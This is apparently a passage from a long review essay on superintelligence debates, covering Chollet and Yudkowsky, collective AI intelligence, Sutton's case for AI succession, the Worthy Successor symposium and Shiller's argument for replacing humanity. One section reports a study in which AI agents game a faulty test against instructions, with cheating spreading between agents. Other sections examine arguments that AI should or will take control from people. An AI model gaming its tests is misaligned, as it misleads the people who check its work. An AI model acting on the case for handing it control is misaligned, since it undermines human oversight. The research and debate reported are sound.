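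Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what follows from our dependence on civilisation. Chollet reasoned that it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI greater than a person, so no single person could do it, and neither could an AI alone. Yudkowsky answered with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed everything that generations of players had worked out together. He also described a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky thought the crowd made poor use of its thousands of brains because human speech is slow.

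Both examples disprove the general rule that no single agent can get further than many people who have put great effort into the same problem, but neither is decisive. AlphaGo Zero could practise without the outside world because a computer can apply the rules of Go and determine who has won. An online forum is a poor model of civilisation, and Evans and colleagues would expect a badly organised crowd to lose.

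The proofs of 2026 support part of each man's argument. Chollet was right that the ability came from civilisation's record, but wrong to infer that a machine with a copy of that record could not get ahead of the people who wrote it. His claim about bottlenecks also holds up better for slow experiments than for thought. Yudkowsky himself conceded that most of the extra speed would be lost. He guessed that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast, AI research might go only fifty times as fast, which would still be a revolution.

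Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion think of intelligence as a property of individual agents. In his most important reply, Yudkowsky questioned what the word "individual" added. Whether people picture a system as "a hundred agents or a single agency", he wrote, the practical consequences are the same if it pursues goals coherently as seen from outside. A firm that loses its customers to a thousand cooperating AI agents is no better off than one that loses them to a single program. The reply applies just as well to the *Science* essay, published nine years later. But it holds only if the agents act coherently, and many groups don't.

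### Collective stupidity

Petter Holme, a network researcher who calls Evans and his colleagues his greatest role models, doubts that the condition will be easy to meet. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), he finds it a hollow argument that AI agents will become collectively intelligent because humans did. Groups can also make themselves stupid, and he cites the falling returns on academic research as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing with group size. Perhaps the forces that make groups smarter and those that make them stupid now cancel out, which would leave both people and the agents that learned from them stuck at about the present level of knowledge.

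Holme offers this as one possible story and says that nobody knows which is true. He would like researchers to find out, and to stop arguing from analogies with human society, as he admits he has just done. The autumn's proofs count against a general stalemate, because AI got further than people had, but they are not evidence that societies of agents work well. On that question, Kim, Gu and colleagues' finding that teams did much worse than single agents at step-by-step planning supports Holme. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is also sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

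In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied one kind of collective failure in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests, for instance by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could hand in correct code and fail, or report the fault. Among the agents that worked alone, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent cheated.

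Vaid then placed agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 percent cheated as well, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater, in which every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

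Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were of one type. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the large networks obeyed the rule, so the cheating did not always last. Cheating on a test also differs from being wrong about the world. Still, a society gains from having many minds only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. If one agent's shortcut spreads to every other agent within a few rounds, a network of 256 agents may contain far fewer than 256 useful opinions.

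The experiments support one of Evans and colleagues' arguments, that training each AI to behave well will not be enough and societies of agents will need institutions like courts and markets. They call this approach "institutional alignment". In Vaid's teams, the same model with the same instructions behaved well or badly depending on what the shared record contained. Vaid's remedies are also institutional, such as accepting a program only after it has passed hidden tests and making sure that honest agents can warn the others before it is accepted.

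But Evans and colleagues also write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, just as a court works no matter who the judge is. The evidence here is against them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. In one of the experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna copied a single accepted cheat 96 percent of the time. The role and the rules were the same, so the difference came almost entirely from the agent's character. Contagious cheating is therefore an avoidable weakness of machine societies. It isn't peculiar to machines, since Vaid modelled the experiments on research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do it.

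### A society that needs people less

The idea of many cooperating machines is now common among people who expect superintelligence. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination between agents as one of four paths from general AI to superintelligence. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that general AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Bostrom's category of collective superintelligence could include such a system from the start.

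A collectively superior AI exists when machines can achieve more without people than people can achieve without AI. Evans and colleagues argue that a society of people and machines achieves more than either could alone. Both can be true, because machines could far outdo people while people still add something, as a good assistant adds something to a brilliant surgeon's work. The social view would rule out a collectively superior AI only if machines could never accomplish much without people, and their essay does not show that.

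As of December 2026, people still add a great deal to most work, though they added little to the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The gap between B and M seems to be closing first in work where a machine can check the answers.

Evans and colleagues insist that humans will remain part of these institutions, because no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. That is a good reason for people to keep some of the roles, but it isn't a reason to expect that they will. If a court works no matter who serves as judge, it also works with an AI judge, and the same is true of the lawyers and the jury. The Sumerian system needed its scribe because nothing else could write. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents and eventually trillions. One trillion would be 125 agents for each person.

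The biological precedent is less comforting than Evans and colleagues suggest. They compare AI to leaps that include the major transitions in evolution, one of which was the origin of animals and plants from single cells. The cells survived as parts of bodies, but most can no longer live on their own.

The social view is therefore more an argument about what form a collectively superior AI would take than an argument against its possibility. It gives good reasons to expect many agents rather than the single machine Good's readers imagined, and to expect people to work among them for some time. Evans and colleagues are less convincing when they warn that fear of a single godlike mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. A policy that defines superintelligence by what a system can do would also cover a society of machines, and Yudkowsky's argument implies that it should.

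This view weakens the idea of a final achievement. If AI continues a series that includes language, writing and law, there is no obvious reason for the series to end with AI, and later steps would belong to the mixed society. Humanity's share of the work in those steps would depend on how long B stays well above M.

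## Richard Sutton and the case for a successor to humanity

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, expects humans to do less and less of the work until AI, or people who have merged with AI, run the world. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for that research. Sutton argues that nobody can prevent succession and that people should be proud of bringing it about, but the prediction that it will come is not enough to justify that pride.

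### Moravec, Page and Musk

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar case in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years, and he thought of them as humanity's children because they would carry on human culture. He expected people to benefit from the robots' work for a time and then fade away like aged parents.

The idea became better known through a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk described it under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. According to his testimony, quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist". Axios' *Musk casts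 himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the word meant Musk cared more about humans than about an AI that might be sentient. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult.

This is Musk's memory of a private conversation eleven years earlier, and it helped his case to show that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not settle what Page said.

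Musk has since moved towards the view he attributed to Page. In a 2014 tweet, reprinted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's main system when it starts and is then no longer needed.) In October 2026 he wrote that propagating superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The philosopher Émile Torres notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity. The post doesn't imply this, since people could send AI to the stars and continue to live on Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk still warns about the dangers of AI.

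Musk has given up on human control of AI, however. In an interview later that month, described in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people could not stay in charge of something far more intelligent than themselves. He expected it to watch people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

### Sutton's four steps

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, recorded the argument in Sutton's own words. It has four steps:

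1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He described all four steps as sure to happen, and Patel agreed with them. Calling succession inevitable requires that much certainty about each step, because small doubts compound. If each step had a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66 percent.

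Nobody speaks for humanity. People do not even agree that humans should remain in control, which the writer Jasmine Sun finds troubling in an interview that Qureshi summarises. But countries can stop a technology without a world government or agreement about how to run the world. In 1987, governments that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined them. Very few organisations can build the most advanced AI, which makes an agreement easier, although AI is far more valuable to its makers than those chemicals were. Sutton also gives researchers as long as they need to understand intelligence, but assumes that governments will be as divided by then as they are now.

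Succession may not depend on researchers working out how intelligence works, though Sutton expects them to do so. AI companies have produced very capable systems by training large language models on enormous amounts of text, without understanding how the models work. Sutton thinks this is the wrong path. He told Patel that language models only mimic people and have no real goals, whereas intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and has to come from experience. He made an exception for mathematics, where a machine can have the goal of finding a proof. The proofs of 2026 fall under that exception, and the models' failures at ordinary office work suggest that he had a point. Still, language models have become much more capable than his criticism would suggest. If companies reach superintelligence this way, people would know much less about their successors than if they understood how intelligence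 works.

There is good evidence that researchers won't stop at the human level. Patel mentioned AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and its successor AlphaZero, which beat AlphaGo. In mathematics, AI systems have already gone beyond what mathematicians managed in decades. People use the human level as a yardstick, but it is not a natural limit for machines, and a company that reached it would have strong commercial reasons to keep going.

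### Does power go to the most intelligent?

Among people, the link between intelligence and power is weak. A country's best mathematicians seldom become president, and seldom want to. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet applies here too. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so comparing species is more useful. Chimpanzees are stronger than people but less intelligent, and they survive only where people leave them room.

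Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Science* essay on collective intelligence, debated Sutton at a conference in 2023. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that history has virtually no instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to accept, since people hunted the moa of New Zealand and the great auk to extinction. In any case, Sutton's step requires only that the less intelligent lose power, as practically every large animal that lives near people has.

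AI could also gain power without taking it by force. If a company whose AI makes the business decisions earns more than one whose managers make them, other companies will be under pressure to let AI decide as well. Managers can refuse, but those who do will lose customers. This is probably the best case for Sutton's claim, and it does not depend on the AI wanting anything. It does depend on delegation being profitable and legal, so voters and courts could slow the shift.

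Yoshua Bengio, another winner of the Turing Award, rejects the assumption that a very intelligent system has to act. He and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that researchers build a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. Sutton would presumably reply that a system without goals isn't intelligent. This is partly a dispute about the word "intelligent", because a machine that could explain any disease would be extremely useful whether or not the word applied to it. Bengio's proposal gives a reason to think that intelligence and power can be kept apart. But companies are now selling agents that act, so they probably won't keep the two apart unless somebody makes them.

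The most intelligent thing might also be a society of people who use AI well, as Evans and colleagues expect. Sutton's conclusion leaves room for this, since he includes augmented humans among the possible successors. Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the difference between augmented humans and separate AI systems matters a great deal. Many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over reject succession by separate AI systems, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Sutton's prediction covers both a future in which people have better brains and one in which there are no people, which makes it more likely to come true but less informative.

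### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

Sutton writes in *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, that one can see AI as a great new stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference in Shanghai the same thing and added that some organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it.

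The conclusion after "in which case" does not follow. Everyone's death is inevitable, but that doesn't make it good, and doctors still try to delay it. If succession is certain, trying to prevent it altogether is pointless, but people can still care when it happens and what the successors are like. Sutton agrees that some forms of succession would be better than others, so trying to bring about a good one would be the sensible response.

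Patel made this point with two examples. A Russian dissatisfied with the tsar in the early 1900s still had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted. And if people learned that the next generation would be Nazis, they would be very worried about handing over power, even though Nazis are human. Patel suggested that people should treat AI as good parents treat children, making sure they have sound values without planning their lives. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk had made a similar comparison in court, saying that one cannot control a very smart child who has grown up, but one can teach it honesty and integrity.

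Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach. He warned against feeling entitled to the future because humans were here first, and pointed out that most people have never had much say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. In the title of his podcast episode with Sutton, *Richard Sutton*, Daniel Faggella claims that humanity never had control in the first place. That is true of most individuals, but the few people who control nuclear weapons breathe the same air as everyone else and usually have children they want to survive. These shared needs have protected the powerless more than their votes have, and an AI might not have any of them.

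Sutton conceded that it was very important for change to be voluntary, and that nobody should impose it on people. This conflicts with his argument that succession is inevitable, because people must be able to refuse a change for it to be voluntary.

Many people would refuse if asked. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, which found that they do not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. People who work on AI see it differently. In Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), an employee of a large AI company says that he would not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but that nobody can stop superintelligence now. Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) cites Teslo's guess that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing over control.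 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports a handover, though Williams doubts him.

The employee's remark also shows how believing that something is inevitable can help make it happen. If everyone who builds AI thinks somebody else would build it anyway, none of them has a reason to stop. At the 2023 conference, Sutton and the other speakers agreed that the path of technological development only appears inevitable, and that individual decisions can matter.

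### Replication and design

Sutton also has reasons for welcoming AI that don't depend on its being inevitable. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. Another is that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is more open to change than someone who thinks it is good. Both are reasonable, but understanding the mind does not require handing power to a machine, and change could make the world worse.

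His most ambitious reason concerns the history of the universe, which he divides into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Plants, animals and people are all replicators, meaning they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing anything about intelligence. A designer who understands a mind can change it deliberately, and much faster than evolution could. Sutton thinks that AIs will eventually design other AIs and that hardly anything interesting will come about through replication.

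This is a striking description of what may be happening, but it does not fit AI in 2026 well. Engineers design a language model's training process and then test the model to find out what it can do, which is closer to breeding a dog than to designing a bridge. The description also gives no reason to prefer the later stages, since nobody thinks a burnt-out star is better than the sun because it comes later.

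Sutton asks people to set aside their human viewpoint and take "the point of view of the universe". In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel argues that the universe has no point of view. She says that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to Sutton, but it doesn't show that AI has no value. If an AI is conscious, its life may matter to it as much as people's lives matter to them.

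### Descendants and replacements

Sutton thinks people can choose how to regard AI. They can call the machines their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or call them "not us" and be horrified. But whatever attitude people take, a parent has to pass something on to a child, and in Moravec's account this is culture.

Today's language models inherit human culture because they learn from human writing. Samuel met a researcher from a large AI company who said he was fine with human extinction because the human spirit would live on in the machines. Sutton can't easily make this argument, because he expects language models to give way to systems that learn from their own experience. He told Patel that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by not using human knowledge. If he is right, the most powerful AI systems will inherit less from people than present ones do, and the case for calling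 them humanity's children will be weaker.

He also suggested that humans might be like the Neanderthals, who he said gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. But Neanderthals were a separate branch of the human family, which modern humans largely replaced. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory, and left only a small share of their DNA in people living today.

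This distinction is central to the AI researcher Nina Panickssery's objection. She accepts that humanity may change beyond recognition if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the one after, and nobody is replaced at any point. Chimpanzee-like apes became humans in roughly this way. She contrasts this with an imaginary case where chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, and they then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The world might be better with the llamas in charge, but the chimpanzees would have no reason to want this.

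Panickssery prefers her own kind, just as she would not let somebody replace her family with kinder and more intelligent strangers, but she does not claim that only biological humans can have value. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this sort of partiality, while Derek Shiller has argued that it should not stop people from giving way to better beings. Panickssery allows that a faithful simulation of her family and its descendants, running at enormous speed, might count as descent. She would also think it worth trying to leave a good AI behind if extinction were nearly certain anyway.

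One can object that a preference isn't right just because evolution gave it to us. People also have an inborn tendency to hurt those who oppose them, and most try to suppress it. But wanting one's children to live is very different, and few people would give up that wish after thinking about it. The harder problem for Panickssery is that her rule protects each generation from replacement without preserving what it values. A thousand small steps, each approved by the people who take it, could lead to a world that the first generation would have hated.

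### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025 Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to replace them. Samuel attended on the condition that she would name only the keynote speakers. She reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. They had different goals. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to make it through the change.

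Faggella told the audience that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more valuable than consciousness, by which he meant the ability to have experiences and to matter morally. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and argued that if AI could carry the flame much further, people should let it. In his view, a worthy successor would therefore have to be conscious and create kinds of bliss and value that people cannot imagine. Faggella also says life should expand what he calls "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean something like the spark of life. Shapiro describes Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

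Faggella's position is more demanding than Sutton's because people could use these criteria to reject a successor, such as an AI that was merely powerful. The criteria are still incomplete, because a conscious being can be miserable or cruel to other conscious beings. People also cannot check whether an AI meets the condition about "kinds of value that people cannot imagine."

### Knowing whether anybody is there

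In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society with astonishing technology and wealth but no conscious beings to enjoy them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Sutton thinks power will inevitably go to whatever is best at achieving goals. On that view, it would go to a system without feelings as readily as to one with them, so the successors might lack the consciousness that Faggella thinks essential.

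Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. Asking it doesn't help much, because a model that has learned from billions of human sentences about pain and joy can write such sentences whether or not it feels anything. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues instead looked in AI systems for fourteen features that scientific theories connect with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to the whole system. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of that time, but saw no obvious technical obstacle to building a system with these features. The method depends on the theories, though, and scientists disagree about which is true. Some philosophers think that no computer program could be conscious.

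Faggella might reply that the stakes justify the risk. If a future of conscious AI would be a million times as valuable as a human one, then even a one percent chance that the AI is conscious would make handing over to it worth ten thousand human futures. But this argument compares handing over now only with never doing so, and people could also wait and try to find out whether the AI is conscious. Waiting a thousand years would use up one millionth of a future that lasts a billion years, whereas handing everything to machines that feel nothing could waste all of it. Someone who takes the cosmic view seriously should therefore be in less of a hurry than anyone else. The main argument against waiting is that people may destroy themselves or lose control of AI in the meantime.

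### Tools, citizens and a wiser civilisation

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

Carson's position is straightforward if AI isn't conscious, since nobody wrongs a hammer by using it. If AI is conscious, the position is much harder to defend. At the 2023 conference, Sutton argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that some of them should be more like citizens. But this is an argument for giving AI rights, and a society can give newcomers rights without giving them control of everything. People regularly do this with immigrants and with their own children. (It becomes difficult if the newcomers can copy themselves a billion times and each copy has a vote.)

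Samuel also rejects succession, but she thinks the usual defence of humanity is too timid. By her account, Pope Leo calls on people in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* to remain "profoundly human", which she reads as a wish to cure diseases but not to augment the species. Samuel replies that humans have always changed: farming altered their jaws, and much later algorithms altered their attention. She wants a humanism that includes a way to judge which changes are good. Her approach avoids tying human worth to a fixed biology, but it mostly leaves open which changes those are, because a person could accept her starting point and still decide to merge with a machine.

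She draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who objects to the word "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* because it leaves out what is most important about being human. The objection applies to all the comparisons that forecasters use. Even if an AI beat eight billion people at every intellectual task, that would not show that it was a better thing to be, and a successor worth having would need to be better in both ways.

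Joseph Carlsmith, the philosopher who estimated the brain's computing power, gave Faggella a different answer. In *Joe Carlsmith*, Faggella summarises it as saying that the successor should be a wiser civilisation, rather than a single AI. Carlsmith treats AI as tools that could help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and come closer to what is actually good. Such a civilisation might one day conclude that AI should take over, but by then it would know far more about consciousness and value.

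This seems the best of the proposals, because it doesn't require anyone to know now what a worthy successor would be. But it depends on people being able to postpone the decision while companies compete to build more powerful systems, and Sutton denies that they can in the first step of his argument. It also depends on honest AI tools. Sutton warned Patel that an AI which absorbs knowledge from its own copies could also take in hidden goals, and that you could "lose your mind this way". A civilisation that learns its philosophy from AI would run the same risk.

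## Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that once people can create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they should bring about the extinction of the human race and leave its resources to those beings. His argument is moral and would apply even if people could easily keep control of the future, whereas Sutton's case for succession rests largely on the claim that nobody can stop it. Shiller appeals to ordinary concern for future generations rather than, like Faggella, to kinds of value that people cannot imagine.

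### From future generations to extinction

The argument runs as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that are like natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out humanity's worst flaws, so these beings can have much better lives than people do.
3. Land, energy, raw materials and effort are limited, and would produce more well-being if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
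4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Once such beings are possible, humanity should therefore arrange its own extinction in their favour.

Shiller mostly takes for granted that people could build conscious minds and choose what those minds are like. He expects these minds to live better than humans do because evolution shaped humans to survive, not to be happy. People age and fall ill, want things they cannot have, and are often cruel to one another. A designer would not need to copy any of this. AI developers are still far from having such control. Vaid's agents, for example, copied their teammates' cheating against explicit instructions.

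Shiller's longest argument is for the principle about future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich themselves a little by warming the planet and making life much worse for people in the future. But a different energy policy would change who meets whom, and so who is born. The people who suffer from the warming would never have existed under that policy, so the warming hasn't made any of them worse off. If causing it is still wrong, it must be because other people with better lives could have existed instead. Shiller infers that people have just as much reason to bring about better lives as to avoid bringing about worse ones.

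This inference does not hold if people owe future generations a decent life but not the best possible one. Severe warming would then be wrong because it would push many lives below that standard, but a prosperous human future would meet it, so nobody would need to replace the humans. Shiller could reply that it also seems wrong to reduce future lives from splendid to merely decent for a trivial gain. That is a fair point, but such a reduction is much less obviously wrong than ruining the climate.

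Under Shiller's plan, humanity would go extinct without force, and nobody would have to die early. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or could raise artificial children instead of biological ones, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. People might keep the right to have natural children. Shiller does not go so far as to call replacement an obligation, but he says it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

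In Shiller's argument, humanity's successors don't have to be more intelligent than people. He expects that AI may equal or surpass human minds by the end of the century, and he counts creativity and insight among the things that can matter in a life. But an AI that outperformed eight billion people at every intellectual task would have no claim to their resources if it felt nothing, while happy beings of ordinary ability would have a strong claim. So even if Musk's forecast came true, that alone would not give people Shiller's reason to step aside.

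### An example with numbers

Suppose the Earth can support ten billion humans, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. The same resources could instead support one of three artificial populations.

| Who lives | Number | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |
| Happier beings who need fewer resources | 40 billion | 20 | 800 billion |
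| Less happy beings who need fewer resources | 40 billion | 5 | 200 billion |
| Happier beings who need more resources | 2 billion | 20 | 40 billion |

On the *total view*, the best outcome has the most welfare altogether, while on the *average view*, it has the most welfare per life. Both views favour replacing humans with 40 billion happier beings. Only the total view favours the 40 billion less happy ones, and only the average view favours the two billion who need more resources. Shiller recommends replacement only if the new lives are significantly better and use resources more efficiently, so he avoids the cases where the views conflict.

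Neither view gives humans special protection. The resources that keep one human alive, with a welfare of 10, could support four happier beings with a combined welfare of 80, so on the total view the best number of humans is zero. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that on either view even extinction without successors could be the better outcome, if what caused it benefited the last people enough. He also notes that the total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

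If nobody can be sure the successors would be conscious, the total view favours replacement as long as the chance that they would be is better than one in eight, since an eighth of 800 billion is 100 billion. Most people would surely refuse that gamble. As with Faggella's argument, they could also wait until they knew more.

The result is different on a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Artificial beings who never exist cannot lose anything, so a human future is not worse for anyone. But if humanity died out, people alive now might lose something, such as the hope of grandchildren, and even a small loss would make replacement the worse choice. Shiller would answer that someone who holds this view will also struggle to explain what is wrong with warming the planet.

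In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) examines a parallel argument for replacing humans with genetically enhanced descendants and finds a similar split among utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, so they have reason to create the happier species, while preference utilitarians want to satisfy preferences, and beings who don't exist yet have none. Rueda also points out that many people would probably refuse to take part, so the replacement would be incomplete.

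A mixed population of humans and artificial beings might not be much of a loss, because the premise about limited resources is open to doubt. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's output. If artificial beings could live elsewhere in the solar system, they would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans. On the total view it would still be slightly better for them to use the Earth as well, but Shiller's argument is much stronger while everyone has to share one planet.

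### The objections Shiller answers

One objection is that human flaws make life better, since an achievement means more to someone who could have failed. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. However, he thinks it very unlikely that people happen to have just the right amount of misery. Nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents do not teach their children to be bad with money so they will appreciate financial stability later. If some flaws improve a life, designers could include them and leave out the rest.

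Medicine might instead remove humans' flaws. Shiller replies that it would be easier to design a new being than to repair one that evolved, and that even a perfected human would need a lot of food and space. He may be wrong that repair would be harder, because anyone who understood minds well enough to build happy ones might also know how to make people happier. The need for food and space is a more lasting problem.

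Some people would also keep humans for the sake of variety, as they keep gorillas and giant pandas. Shiller answers that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humans have destroyed much natural variety. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. If the human species is still worth preserving, he would accept keeping a token number of people in small communities. In the example above, a hundred thousand humans would use one hundred-thousandth of the resources. This proposal resembles Musk's picture of people as chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

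Shiller allows that some readers will find his conclusion so unacceptable that they decide one of his assumptions must be false. They could deny that people can create artificial minds, or that people could ever know they had done so. He thinks this objection is reasonable but that it leaves the moral question unanswered. They could also deny that people owe future generations much, which he considers extreme. Or they could hold that humans have an irreplaceable value.

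### What makes extinction bad

How strongly someone objects to replacement depends partly on what they think is bad about extinction. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of *going extinct* from the state of *being extinct*. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early. Émile Torres sorts views about the state into three groups and asks how each would judge an extinction caused by a superintelligence.

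| View | Once nobody is left | If a superintelligence killed everyone | If it persuaded everyone not to have children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Nothing further is bad | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Much more is lost | Terrible, also because of everything that will now never happen | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Things are better than before | Terrible while it happened, followed by an improvement | Good |

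Parfit gave the classic argument that extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths themselves. He thought that the difference between killing 99 percent of humanity and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 percent, because only the death of everyone ends all that people might still have done. Some writers count the future lives lost and estimate as many as 10⁵⁸, mostly digital people in computer simulations. Others point to art, science or unfinished projects. Pro-extinctionists include David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and environmentalists who want people to stop having children so that other species can recover. Very few pro-extinctionists would accept killing anyone.

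Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist, but still thinks that a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. It would kill more than eight billion people, and those who saw it coming could not take comfort in knowing that others would survive. If a superintelligence killed everyone instantly and without warning, equivalence theorists would disagree about whether a painless death harms the person who dies.

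Philosophers also disagree about what "humanity" means. Bostrom uses it for intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. On definitions like these, humanity might survive even if an AI killed every human being. Shiller's place among the three groups depends on the definition. If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, he is a pro-extinctionist, though he wants more good lives, while Benatar wants no new human lives. If it includes artificial descendants, Shiller wants humanity to continue in a better form, as many further-loss theorists do. An equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in a gradual and voluntary replacement, but would need some other reason to recommend it.

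Vilaça (2026) replies to Torres in the same journal with *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*. He complains that Torres says philosophers lack a robust framework for this question without properly reviewing their work, and reports that one Google Scholar search returned 259 texts. He also thinks that imagined superintelligences distract from threats for which there is better evidence, and he objects to Torres applying the label "digital eugenics" to an earlier paper that Vilaça co-wrote.

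The complaint about the label is fair, since that paper proposed artificial successors only if humanity was dying out anyway. The other complaints are weaker. A count of search results doesn't show that any of the texts answers Torres's question, and Torres openly doubts that a superintelligence will kill everyone, asking only what would follow if one did. Vilaça also finds it unclear why these three views should be the main ones, but accepts that the overview may be useful as an introduction.

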